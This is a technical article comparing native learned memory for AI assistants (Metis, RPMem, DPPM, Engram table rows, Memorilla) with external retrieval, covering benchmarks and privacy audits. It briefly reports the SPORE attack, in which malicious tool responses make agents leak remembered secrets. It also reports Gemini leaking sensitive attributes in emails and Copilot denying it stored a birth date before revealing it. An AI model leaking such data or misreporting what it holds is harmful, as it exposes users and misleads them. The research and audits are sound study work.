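A model learns little about remembering and forgetting on request from ordinary web text, so the Metis team generated training data from 27 public benchmarks. The main set has 357,000 examples and about 406 million tokens. It trains the model to remember, update, forget or reflect on information, in response to explicit commands or facts mentioned in passing, with irrelevant turns mixed in. Another 609,000 examples address known weaknesses of this kind of memory. Some train the model not to confuse Alice's age with Bob's, and others train it not to mention that Alice likes burgers when answering an unrelated maths question.

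In the main tests, the model processes a history once and then has to answer questions with the text gone. State of AI reports these scores for the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters:

| Test | Metis-27B | Temp-LoRA | δ-mem | Backbone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (Gold) | 26.7 | – | – | about 0.1 |
| NextMem | 50.8 | about 31 | – | 17.8 |
| MemOps | 24.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 | – |
| The team's own test set | 73.8 | 23.9 | 15.0 | – |

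Temp-LoRA, the strongest of these baselines, trains a temporary adapter on the history. Metis beat it by a wide margin, and the LoCoMo result shows that the state carries information from one exchange to another. The margin is largest on the Metis team's own test set, which probably resembles the training data most closely. LoCoMo was also one of the 27 sources of that data, so Metis's score on it may be inflated unless training and testing used different conversations. Lei and colleagues built δ-mem on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so some of δ-mem's deficit may be due to a difference in model size.

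The team also removed parts of the design from the 4-billion-parameter version to see what each contributed. Removing the step that selects important tokens reduced overall performance by 61%. Removing the normalisation of lookups reduced it by 28%, and removing the separate memory query reduced it by 12%. The gated delta rule performed about the same as a simpler update on short histories but clearly better on long ones.

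Another experiment replaced the 1,024-dimensional memory state with an approximation that used only 64 independent directions and kept 99.9% of the performance. If the state is a square matrix, a provider could store each user's state in about an eighth of the space. The result also suggests that Metis doesn't fail on long histories simply because the matrix is full, though the tests may have contained too few facts to fill it.

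### How much the state retains

State of AI reports that Metis's recall gets worse once a single update contains more than a few hundred words, and that successive updates interfere with one another over a long history. The main training examples average only about 1,100 tokens, so Metis had little training on anything longer.

Nie and colleagues measured how serious this is on long histories by comparing native memory systems with the ordinary method of putting the full history into the prompt. All the models below have 4 billion parameters except M+, which has 8 billion.

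| System | What it keeps | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PersonaMem (1M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full history | All the text | 69.55 | 42.20 | 33.60 |
| Metis, as released | Fixed-size state | 9.35 | 7.40 | 37.20 |
| Metis, retrained | Fixed-size state | 25.06 | 8.80 | 36.00 |
| δ-mem | Fixed-size state | 16.88 | 11.20 | 31.60 |
| M+ | Pools of hidden vectors, with search | 46.43 | 27.40 | 27.80 |
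| MemOnce | Growing bank of hidden vectors, with search | 67.01 | 47.40 | 48.00 |

Metis did very badly on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test recall of particular things people said. Retraining it for a fairer comparison helped on LoCoMo, so the original training was part of the problem, but it hardly helped on LongMemEval. Nie and colleagues are promoting a rival design, so there is reason for some caution about how well they ran Metis.

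However, on PersonaMem, which tests how well a model adapts to a user's changing traits and preferences, Metis scored slightly higher with a million tokens of history than the model that had all the text. An outside test on PERMA, another personalisation benchmark, supports this. *RPMem* (2026), which introduces a separate learned memory for each user, reports that the 9-billion-parameter Metis chose the right answer 80.2% of the time, against 78.2% for the same backbone with the full history and 32.4% with no history. Metis, which had no training on PERMA, did better than full context in two of the four main settings and worse in the other two.

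A fixed-size state seems better at keeping a general impression of a user than at keeping particular facts. A general impression could be enough to suggest a restaurant she would like. To answer the question about amoxicillin, however, the assistant needs one fact from one remark, the kind of memory Metis handles worst.

Apart from the full history, the two systems with the best recall in the table both include a search. Nie and colleagues call MemOnce native, but it works much like a vector store. It splits the history into chunks of 512 tokens, keeps 64 hidden vectors from each, and uses cosine similarity to pick the 64 chunks closest to the question. Unlike a vector store, it uses small trained networks to convert the chunks directly into a form the model's attention can use, without turning them back into text. The bank grows with the history, so the history doesn't have to fit into a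 fixed space.

Picking the top 64 chunks blocks gradients just as picking the top five records does. Nie and colleagues therefore gave the search its own training objective. A larger model labelled the earlier turns that contained the evidence for each answer, and they trained the search to rank those turns highly. Engineers can train an external store's retriever in the same way, so the blocked gradient is inconvenient but not a decisive reason to give up retrieval.

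### Unrelated memories and worse answers

Unlike an external record, a native state is used in every reply, whether or not its contents are relevant. Metis can control how much of the memory enters the calculation, and its training penalised irrelevant use. According to State of AI, when its memory held irrelevant material, the 4-billion-parameter version still scored 22 points below its backbone on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit.

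Nie and colleagues found a larger effect in mathematics. They loaded each system with 32,000 tokens of memory and then gave it ordinary tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Metis scored 23.5%, while the backbone with the same material in its prompt scored 92%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score fell only from 72.8% to 71.7%. The effect may be larger on GSM8K because a word problem needs a chain of correct steps, so small disturbances add up, while a multiple-choice question needs one right choice.

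Some other native memory methods do little harm. δ-mem and MemOnce both scored 91% on the same word problems. δ-mem may do so little harm partly because it stores so little, but MemOnce also had good recall. Fine-tuning all the backbone's weights on the material scored 40.5% on GSM8K and 52.0% on MMLU, which was worse overall than Metis. This result counts against the simplest way to combine memory with continual learning, which is to keep training the whole model on what users tell it.

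### The comparison nobody has made fairly

The central claim for native memory is that it can do better than retrieval, but the main results for Metis barely test this. They compare Metis with other systems that hold memory in parameters or states, under the rule that the original text is no longer available, which excludes external memory by definition. The paper does include some tests with retrieval, but State of AI notes that these use a simple search for the five most similar passages, which is much less capable than what a production system would have.

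δ-mem has a similar gap. Lei and colleagues compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with MemoryBank, an early external memory system. Both scored lower on LoCoMo than the backbone did with no memory system added, so beating them doesn't establish much.

Retriever quality makes a large difference. When Nie and colleagues gave A-MEM, the external system that links related notes, a dedicated model to rerank its search results, its LoCoMo score rose from 43.57 to 60.39. In the same paper, Metis scored 9.35, or 25.06 after retraining. The answers may have come from different language models, so the gap is inexact, but it is large enough to put the burden of proof on proponents of native memory.

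A fair test would use the same backbone and histories for both kinds of memory, and allow each the same time per question and storage per user. It would include a well-tuned retriever with reranking and count the resources used to write the memories. State of AI adds that the Metis paper doesn't prominently report how many parameters the memory blocks add, or what resources it would take to store a state for each user and swap it in and out. Without those figures, it is hard to judge the claim that a fixed-size state is cheaper to serve.

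The Metis paper describes Metis as an early research system and calls a hybrid of native and external memory an important direction. It doesn't claim that Metis has replaced external memory. That reading of the results seems right. A native state could supply a general sense of the user with little computation per question, while an external record supplied the exact wording of her allergy.

### Whether anyone has shipped it

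Anyone can download the complete weights of IAAR-Shanghai's *Metis-9B* from its page, and the team has also released versions of Metis with 4 and 27 billion parameters. But the team describes the software as a research preview, and the licence forbids commercial use.

As of December 2026, there was no clear public evidence that any provider had shipped native memory for individual users. The four large consumer assistants all appear to use external memory, and RedMem-Store keeps its users' memories as records outside the model. A smaller company could be selling native memory to businesses without much publicity. Engram is an obvious candidate because it targets businesses.

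## The middle position: a separate learned memory for each user

Some researchers accept that memory can be learned but want each user's memory in a separate file that the provider can remove.

In *User as Engram*, a paper from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) argues for a separate learned memory for each user by distinguishing a user's facts from the skill of reasoning about them. The facts are private and differ from person to person, so each user needs a separate store. The reasoning skill, such as recognising that someone allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin, is useful to everybody, so a provider can train it once and share it.

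### What an adapter adds to a layer

The usual separate file is a LoRA adapter. Each layer of a model contains several weight matrices, and a matrix *W* turns a list of numbers *x* into a new list *Wx*. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) leaves *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *x* and the output both have 4,096 numbers, *W* contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and *B* has 4,096 rows of 8. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 weights in *W*. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses these sizes as its example, gives the general count as the rank times the combined number of inputs and outputs.

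The adapter applies to every token the model processes. *A* reduces each *x* to eight numbers, and *B* turns them into a change in the output. The output for a sentence unrelated to allergies stays the same only if *Ax* is zero, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

A provider could train an adapter for each user by gradient descent and retrain it after every chat, but this would take a lot of computation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) replaces the repeated training with a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a text *c* and outputs the adapter, Δ*W* = *H*(*c*).

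Training *H* involves running the same frozen model twice, once with the text in the prompt and once with only the question in the prompt and the adapter that *H* made from the text. *H* is adjusted until the two runs give similar probabilities for each next token. After training on enough different texts, *H* can produce an adapter for a new text in a single forward pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which describes a newer version, notes that gradients flow back through the adapter to the generator. A wrong answer can therefore be used to improve how the system writes its memories, which is not possible with a top-five search.

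The method now works on large models. *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, and no document in the prompt, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with about 63% without an adapter. The test supplied the correct preceding words at every step and measured how well the model could continue the document, which is easier than answering questions about it.

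### How RPMem merges sessions

An adapter made from the March chat contains nothing from April, and simply combining the adapters works badly. *RPMem*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Fudan University and Alibaba, reports that stacking the adapters from all of a user's sessions gave 13.8% accuracy on the personalisation benchmark PERMA, where guessing among the eight options would give 12.5%.

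RPMem merges the sessions before it makes an adapter:

1. A frozen text encoder and a small trained network compress each session into a latent memory *q*, a block of 36 × 8 × 512 numbers. The block is the same size however long the session was.
2. A gate merges *q* with the memory *h* built up so far.
3. A decoder turns the merged memory into an adapter for the frozen backbone.

The gate's formula is

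*h*_t = *z*_t *h*_(t−1) + (1 − *z*_t) *q*_t

where *t* counts sessions and the multiplication is number by number. The gate computes *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, from the old memory and the new session. Suppose that one number in the old memory is 0.80 and its counterpart in the new session is 0.20. If *z* is 0.9 there, the result is 0.74, and the old content mostly survives. If *z* is 0.1, the result is 0.26.

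Each number in the block has its own *z*. In a test on two of PERMA's settings, the full gate scored 85.0%, while a gate with a single *z* for the whole block scored 53.4%.

The researchers measured 36.6 mebibytes of stored data per user. If each number takes four bytes, the merged memory works out to only about 0.6 mebibytes of that. The rest is the finished adapter, which the provider could regenerate when needed. Because the merged memory doesn't depend on a particular backbone, the provider can also move it to another by training a new decoder.

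### RPMem's scores and what they depend on

The main comparison used Qwen3-8B as the answering model for every system except Metis-9B, which has its own backbone. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. PrefEval tests whether a model still follows a preference after many turns on other topics.

| Method | PERMA | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval after 70 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPMem | 85.5 | 40.2 | 72.4 |
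| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 31.1 | 45.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 55.5 | 30.3 | 54.6 |
| Mem0 | 49.8 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| LightMem | 48.4 | 30.5 | 79.1 |
| Metis-9B | 80.2 | 29.6 | 39.1 |

RPMem did best on PERMA and PersonaMem-v2. On PrefEval, the external system LightMem scored higher after 10 and 70 turns, but RPMem scored higher after 300, with 74.8% against 73.5%. RPMem took 0.043 seconds to add a session to a history of 64 sessions, while Mem0, which calls a language model to extract facts, took 12.6 seconds.

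There are several reasons to discount the accuracy figures. The researchers trained the gate separately on each benchmark's own training questions, while the external systems and Metis had no such training. The gate also accounts for most of the result. When the researchers attached it to SHINE, another adapter generator, SHINE's score on PERMA rose from 28.6% to 84.3%. Qwen3-8B scored about 61% on PERMA with no history, so the answer options must reveal a good deal about which answer is correct.

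A fairer test used gates trained on PERMA to answer PersonaMem-v2 questions. RPMem's score fell to 36.3%, still five points above the score with the full history in the prompt. So some of the advantage carries over to a benchmark the gates were not trained on.

RPMem did much worse on questions about particular facts. In a version of LoCoMo that supplies only the sessions containing the evidence, it answered 17.0% of questions correctly, almost the same as Metis-9B. Plain retrieval scored 22.0%, and a model with those sessions in its prompt scored 63.0%. The amoxicillin question is closer to this test than to PERMA.

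### Old sessions fade

For each number in RPMem's memory, the shares of all past sessions add up to 1, so each new session reduces the shares of older ones. A session that introduced a new subject kept on average 12% of its original contribution after five more sessions and 8% after ten. A session that added detail to a known subject kept 6% after five and 3% after ten. Later sessions on the same subject weakened a session's contribution more than sessions on other subjects did. If this holds for medical facts, a chat about hay fever would weaken the memory of a penicillin allergy more than a chat about a holiday would.

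These shares may exaggerate the practical loss. RPMem's accuracy on PERMA was 86.7% right after the relevant session and 86.5% after further sessions. A faint trace may be enough to pick the right option out of eight, but not necessarily to produce the name of a drug.

*DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory two paths to reduce the fading. One path takes a weighted average of all past segments, so an early segment doesn't have to survive a long series of updates. The other uses the delta rule to register changes in order, because an average doesn't show whether the user gave up meat and then went back to it or did the reverse. A learned mixture of the two produces the adapter.

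Fading was measured by changing one preference in a history and recording how much the merged memory changed. After 32 further segments, the change in RPMem's memory was 27% of its original size when the memory was trained on PersonaMem-v2 and 12% when it was trained on PrefEval. For DPPM, the corresponding figures were 97% and 67%.

Their results also test RPMem independently. With the smaller Qwen3-4B backbone, RPMem scored 45.7% on PersonaMem-v2 and DPPM scored 54.2%. Putting the full history in the prompt gave 33.0%, and Metis-9B scored 29.1%. Chen and colleagues trained both memories on each benchmark, as in RPMem's own evaluation, so the results confirm that the method works under those conditions but don't make the comparison with retrieval any fairer.

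The most worrying results are on questions that test whether the model wrongly attributes someone else's information to the user. RPMem answered only 13.7% of these correctly. DPPM raised this to 50.2%, which is still poor. If the user says that her mother can't take penicillin, an assistant with either memory could easily treat the allergy as the user's.

### Writing a fact into a few rows of a table

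Li uses adapters only for the shared reasoning skill, not for facts. His method needs a model with a memory table, a DeepSeek design called Engram (unrelated to the start-up of the same name). At each position in the text, the model hashes the last few tokens, which means that a fixed formula converts them into row numbers, so the same tokens always lead to the same rows. The model reads those rows from a large table and adds their contents, scaled by a gate, to its calculation.

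To store a doctor's name, the software takes a phrase such as "My doctor's name is Dr." and works out which rows of the table its last tokens lead to, about 16 in Li's models. It then adjusts those rows until the model completes the phrase with the right name. The user's file contains only the changed rows. The server copies them into the table when the user sends a message and restores the original rows afterwards. A hundred facts take up 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for the adapters in Li's tests.

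The change is local. Li wrote 16 facts and measured the effect in every layer at all the other positions in the sentence. The effect was exactly zero because those positions read unchanged rows.

Li compared this with adapters on the same model in a contamination test. For each of 20 invented users, he stored the facts in one way or the other, then measured the model's loss on 262,000 tokens of unrelated text. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, started at about 0.73 bits per byte.

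| Memory | Average increase in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|
| Adapter for each user | 1.78 |
| Table rows for each user | 0.00005 |

The adapters more than tripled the loss. Over three repetitions the average increase was about 33,000 times that of the table rows.

The direction of this result follows from the design, since an adapter acts on every token and a row only on some. The size of the effect probably doesn't generalise to other adapters. Li trained a high-rank adapter for 1,500 steps on a model with 1.22 billion parameters. RPMem's generated adapters lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by only 1.8 points on MMLU, 1.4 on GSM8K and 3.8 on IFEval. Li also found that on four larger instruction-tuned models, adapters made answers to indirect questions worse for at most 20% of users, compared with 85% on his small model.

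### Indirect questions, and the comparison with retrieval

An indirect question requires the model to use a fact that the question doesn't ask for. Li's example is a user who is about to visit her daughter in California and asks where to go for a heart check-up. With table rows alone, the model answered 23% of such questions. Li therefore added one shared adapter, trained on ten other users to reason from stored facts. With the rows and the shared adapter, the model answered 44%, compared with 6% when each user had a separate adapter instead. Over three repetitions, the averages were 41% and 7%. With either method, the model recalled facts almost perfectly when asked directly.

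The shared adapter itself raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.39, but this change is the same for every user and contains none of the test users' facts. The advantage also shrank from about seven times to about three when Li first trained the model to answer questions.

Li also compared the table with retrieval as the number of stored facts grew. Each user had 34 facts, and he added facts from other invented users until the search covered 1,000. The table's score stayed at 44%. Retrieval with Qwen2.5-3B, a model about two and a half times as large, started at 55% or more but fell below the table's score at about 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, it was 14 points lower.

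This crossover is weaker evidence about real assistants than it seems. The added facts went into the retrieval store but not into the user's table, which still held only 34. When Li put more facts into one table, on a smaller model, the right word came first 68% of the time with 100 facts but only 35% with 1,000. The added facts also came from people with the same kinds of details, so the search had to pick one cardiologist out of many, whereas an ordinary external memory would search only the user's own records. When retrieval used the same shared adapter, it stayed ahead of the table throughout, scoring 54% with 34 facts and 47% with 1,000.

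That last result suggests that much of the benefit comes from teaching the model to use memories, wherever they are stored. PersonaMem-v2 suggests the same, since a trained memory helped a lot while having the entire history in the prompt helped the untrained models very little.

Hashing also makes the table sensitive to wording. After Li stored a favourite spice under "My favorite spice is", the model ranked the right answer about 1,400th among possible next tokens when given the phrase "I love the spice". He fixed this by storing the fact under every expected phrasing, and then got 96.9% on reworded questions, against 75.0% for the best retrieval baseline. This fix only covers phrasings that someone has anticipated. A question that ends with "the amoxicillin my dentist prescribed" would not lead to rows written for "I am allergic to", so the table would miss the allergy for much the same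 reason a keyword search would.

It also usually fails to join two facts by itself. Li stored "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" and asked where the doctor works. On questions of this kind, the model was right 90.6% of the time when the question's wording matched the second stored fact, but only 12.9% of the time when it had to connect the two facts.

All these results come from models with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters, which Li had to train himself because DeepSeek had published the design without trained weights. Larger models might make better use of the rows, but they would probably have the same trouble with wording, because the hash causes it.

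### When two users phrase a fact alike

The hash depends only on the words, so "My doctor's name is Dr." maps to the same rows for everyone. Li's paper says at one point that different users' facts land in separate rows and that many users can share one table without loss, but its appendices show that neither claim holds when people use the same phrases, as they usually would.

In one test he put a user's facts into a table and then added two sets of company facts. The model's recall of the user's facts fell only from 66% to 64%. He then added a second user whose facts followed the same sentence patterns as the first user's. Recall fell to 8% for the first user and was 67% for the second, because the later write had replaced most of the earlier one. In another test, which stored every user's rows in one table, 46% of the probes for leaks between users produced another user's answer.

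Li's recommended design avoids this because the table contains only one user's rows at a time. The rate fell to 6.1%, or 7 of 114 probes, and he attributes the remainder to users who happened to have the same answer. He also tried mixing each user's account number into the hash, so the same phrase led to different rows for different users. That nearly eliminated leaks but reduced recall, since the model had never learned to read those rows.

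Keeping users' memories separate depends on the serving software, as it does with adapters. Commercial servers usually process several users' messages in one batch to save computation, but Li's server handles them one at a time. He says batching would require an extra lookup step in each memory layer, which he hasn't benchmarked.

### Good at style, bad at knowing what is missing

An assistant should also recognise when it has no record of something. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested this by training a separate adapter on the history of each of 50 invented users. The test questions covered both facts in the history and facts deliberately left out of it, such as whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy.

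| Memory | Right when the fact was present | Right when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, told to say when something had not come up | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Retrieval, with a similar instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |

Without the instruction, a model with an adapter almost always invented an answer. The instruction helped a lot, but the model still got nearly half of the absent facts wrong. Retrieval can show the model that a search found nothing relevant, but an adapter gives no such signal.

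Although retrieval scored 99%, the same system failed on nearly two thirds of the facts that were present, which suggests that it too often reported that something hadn't come up. With drug allergies, this error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a missed allergy could kill a patient, while an invented one may deprive her of a useful antibiotic.

Adapters did better at style, but this strength is less well established than their weakness on absent facts. On text by 50 authors, they improved the model's predictions of each author's next words by 0.47 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 0.06 for retrieval. This is plausible because style affects every sentence and an adapter acts on every token. But when Deng repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect almost disappeared, while the adapters' disadvantage on absent facts grew from 46 to 79 points.

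In a test with real product reviews, adapters predicted a user's star rating correctly 31.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common rating would have been correct 59.5% of the time. When Deng restricted the output to the digits 1 to 5, the score rose to 100%, and he concludes that the adapters had mainly stopped the model from following the format instructions. But a perfect score at predicting people's opinions is hard to believe and may indicate a flaw in the test.

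### Keeping the text as well

If learned memories are better at general impressions and text is better at exact facts, a provider could use both. The most direct evidence for this comes from *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Stanford and other universities. A frozen encoder turns each past conversation or document into an embedding, which is stored. A trained module takes the user's question and all the stored embeddings as input, not just the closest matches, and produces 16 memory tokens. These are lists of numbers that the frozen language model processes alongside the question.

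One of the paper's examples closely resembles the amoxicillin case. A user who once mentioned her iron-deficiency anaemia asks which foods would give her more energy. The question and the earlier remark share no useful words. With retrieval, the model gave general advice about complex carbohydrates, while with Memorilla it recommended food rich in iron.

Memorilla had the highest average score across eight benchmarks and was best on five of them. It scored 44.6% on PersonaMem-v2, against 30.9% for the best alternative, though it had extra training on that benchmark. On PubMedQA, which uses short medical texts, it scored 59%, below retrieval's 67%.

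Fallahpour and colleagues also counted the questions each method answered correctly, and the figures below come from their totals. Retrieval here means putting the 50 most similar passages into the prompt.

| Test | Only Memorilla | Only retrieval | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 (user preferences) | 27.1% | 9.2% | 53.8% |
| FactKG (checking claims) | 15.9% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 18.6% | 17.2% | 74.2% |
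| PubMedQA (medical research) | 13.0% | 21.0% | 80.0% |

The two methods fail on different questions, which is the main requirement for a useful hybrid. But the last column is an upper limit that assumes the system always chooses the correct answer when either method produces it. It is also inflated on FactKG, where every claim is either true or false, so two systems guessing independently would have at least one right answer 75% of the time. The gains on PersonaMem-v2 and TriviaQA are more convincing because these tests required written answers.

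Choosing between the two answers may be difficult. Deng trained a small classifier to choose between an adapter and retrieval from the question alone, and it did better than methods based on the model's own confidence. But his questions about absent facts may have been recognisable by their wording, so the classifier might do worse on real questions. It would be simpler to give the model both the memory tokens and the retrieved text, but Fallahpour and colleagues have not yet tested this. They acknowledge that Memorilla can lose exact names, which is a reason to keep the text for details such as prescriptions.

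Memorilla also needs access to the language model's internals, so a developer couldn't add it to a closed model accessed over the internet. Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, avoid this by storing the knowledge in the weights of a separate small model. The main model sends it queries in ordinary text and reasons over the replies. The researchers built MEMO for collections of documents, and a version for personal memory would require training a small model for every user.

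A provider can also keep the text as the main record and treat the adapter as disposable. *vSFT* (2026) notes that with a hypernetwork, a provider can store and edit an adapter's contents in plain language and generate the adapter only when needed. If an October test showed that the user was not allergic to penicillin after all, she could correct one sentence and the software would make a new adapter from the corrected text. *vSFT* uses the technique to improve agents from a supervisor's feedback, and doesn't test it on personal memory.

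## What each kind of memory leaks, and to whom

A user who mentions her penicillin allergy wants the assistant to remember it when she asks about amoxicillin, but she may not want anyone else to know about it. The information could reach the provider that runs the assistant, people who receive messages the assistant writes, the next person to use her account, a thief who copies the stored files, or another user of the same service.

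A safeguard against one kind of leak often does not prevent the others. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 works, gives the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction. The company hosting the memory can see when the assistant reads it, the booking service can see which appointment the assistant chooses, and a later session may recover the restriction from a summary. Encrypting the database would not hide the appointment from the booking service.

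### The provider, and what five assistants keep

With either kind of memory, the provider receives what the user types, unless the model runs on the user's own device. External memory makes the information easier to exploit, because software can search a database for every customer with a drug allergy. With adapters or memory states, the provider would have to load each user's file and question the model. That would be slower and less accurate, but it offers little protection, because the provider has both the file and the model and has probably kept the chats. Adapters and memory states also give the user no text to inspect.

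Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured how much external memory keeps in practice. In June and July 2026 they audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes on subjects including health, money, family and sensitive life events. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than the model's general knowledge.

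A program then posed as these people in chats with each assistant. In some accounts it mentioned the facts while asking for help with something such as an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In others it pasted in a note or message containing phrases like "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers tested each account with its memory intact, after deleting the chat history, and after deleting the saved memories too. They ran about 3,800 sessions in all. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements had matched human ones on 99% of a sample.

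The table shows how many of 83 attributes persistent memory still held after the researchers deleted the chats, for accounts where the facts had come up naturally. The counts are converted from percentages, and Replika's total is calculated from the reported average.

| Assistant | In the memory list users can see | Named in reply to "What do you remember about me?" | Recovered by a question about each attribute | Found in any of these ways |
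|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

ChatGPT kept the most, including 91% of the health attributes. Claude kept the fewest, but these included every financial one.

Jarin and colleagues describe the gap between visible and actual memory as "around 20%", a difference in percentage points. On average, asking about each of the 83 attributes recovered 42% of them, while the visible list contained 21%, a gap of 21.2 points. Users could therefore see about half of what the questions recovered, not a fifth. In the accounts with pasted text, the gap was 25.5 points.

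The gap varied widely around the average. Claude had no gap in the accounts with natural mentions, while Gemini and Copilot accounted for about three fifths of the total gap because they showed no list. Google began to offer a memory summary in November, after the audit, so Gemini's gap may now be smaller.

Pasted text with memory phrases raised Copilot's total of saved attributes from 33 to 54 and Claude's from 26 to 39. Claude began to save email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Overall, the assistants acknowledged saving identifiers such as passport numbers least often, at 30%. ChatGPT acknowledged saving 80% of the health attributes in pasted text, such as a penicillin allergy, compared with 3% for Claude.

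### The people who receive its messages

An assistant that can send email can pass a memory to someone outside the service. Jarin and colleagues tested only Gemini for this, because it was the only one of the five assistants that could send the email by itself. They counted a leak when an attribute appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the current chat. Gemini leaked the attribute being tested 31.9% of the time, and it leaked 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a blood type, surgery after a miscarriage and heavy drinking. The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out memories, so 31.9% is not an estimate of how often ordinary emails leak them.

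Attackers can also get at memories through an agent's tools. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called SPORE, in which malicious responses from a tool led agents to include remembered secrets in their later requests to tools. Keeping each user's memory separate didn't prevent this, because each agent leaked the secrets of the user it was serving. An assistant may also reveal a fact without stating it. If it orders medicine and rules out every penicillin-type antibiotic, the pharmacy can guess that the user is allergic to penicillin.

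With external memory, software can withhold some records when the assistant writes to an outsider. Native memory, such as an adapter or memory state, contains no lines of text to withhold. The provider could switch the whole memory off for messages to other people, but then the assistant couldn't tell a doctor about the user's allergy.

Training a model on conversations may also weaken its judgement about what to disclose. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B, on office tasks such as scheduling. They prepared two sets of 3,000 examples. In one, the assistant used the user's emails and files without asking, and in the other it did the same tasks equally well but asked permission. Neither set contained a privacy violation.

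PrivacyLens is a set of 493 scenarios in which an agent has to decide whether sharing something is appropriate. Training on the examples without permission requests reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70% relative to the original models, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the examples with permission requests reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%. On CIMemories, which tests whether a model brings up facts from earlier sessions where they don't belong, the examples without permission requests caused a smaller average drop of 15%.

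Existing datasets had milder effects. Training on conversations about emotional situations reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PrivacyLens by 24%, and by 33% when the researchers added irrelevant personal details to the examples. Customer-support chats reduced it by 17%, and code that prints its internal variables reduced it by 20%. School maths problems made almost no difference. After training on the emotional and customer-support conversations, the models did about as well as before on tests of safety and common sense, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would miss the problem.

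The damage seems to come from changing the weights. Goel and colleagues found no significant loss of privacy when they instead put up to 256 examples of the same overeager behaviour into the prompt. This favours external memory, which changes only the prompt, but it is a stronger argument against training shared weights on users' chats, which contain plenty of emotional conversation and personal detail. Nobody knows yet whether a generated adapter or a memory state would cause the same damage, because the study covered only ordinary fine-tuning of models that are now old. Removing the most harmful tenth of the emotional conversations reduced the drop from 24% to 15%, so careful selection of training data helps but does not fully solve the problem.

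### The next person to use the account

If the user shares her account with her partner, the assistant treats them as one person, so he can ask it about her health. Her main defence is to delete the memory before he asks. Jarin and colleagues tested this defence by deleting the saved memories as well as the chats, waiting 48 hours and asking again. The table gives the percentage of answers to direct questions that disclosed the correct attribute. For the "before" columns, they had deleted the chats but not the saved memories.

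| Assistant | Natural mentions, before | Natural mentions, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

ChatGPT could still describe a user's bowel disease and drug use after the researchers had deleted everything they could. Claude and Gemini did much better, but every assistant disclosed something in at least one test.

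These figures need some caution. Copilot's are odd because deletion removed almost nothing from one set of accounts and nearly everything from the other. Delays in processing the deletions may partly explain this. Gemini's option to delete all memories was missing, so the researchers had to use another method. A correct guess by chance is unlikely for a rare diagnosis but quite possible for relationship status. The audit covered only two invented people and only free accounts.

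Asking the assistant is not a reliable way to check what information it holds. In one case, Copilot denied storing a birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative question.

No comparable audit of native memory exists, because no consumer assistant is known to use it. A later user of the account could presumably ask the same questions, and the account holder would have no list to check beforehand. Her last resort would be simpler, though, because the provider could discard her whole adapter or state at once.

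### A thief with the files

A thief who copies an external store usually gets readable text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which one misconfigured server let anyone read hundreds of millions of assistant messages from tens of millions of people.

Text can sometimes be recovered from its embedding, though some organisations store only embeddings on the assumption that it can't. Researchers can train one model to guess the text and another to improve the guess by comparing its embedding with the stored one. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this method on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related requests word for word and 24.5% of general ones. With Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and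 18.5%. Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning, though the study didn't measure how often they contained the sensitive detail.

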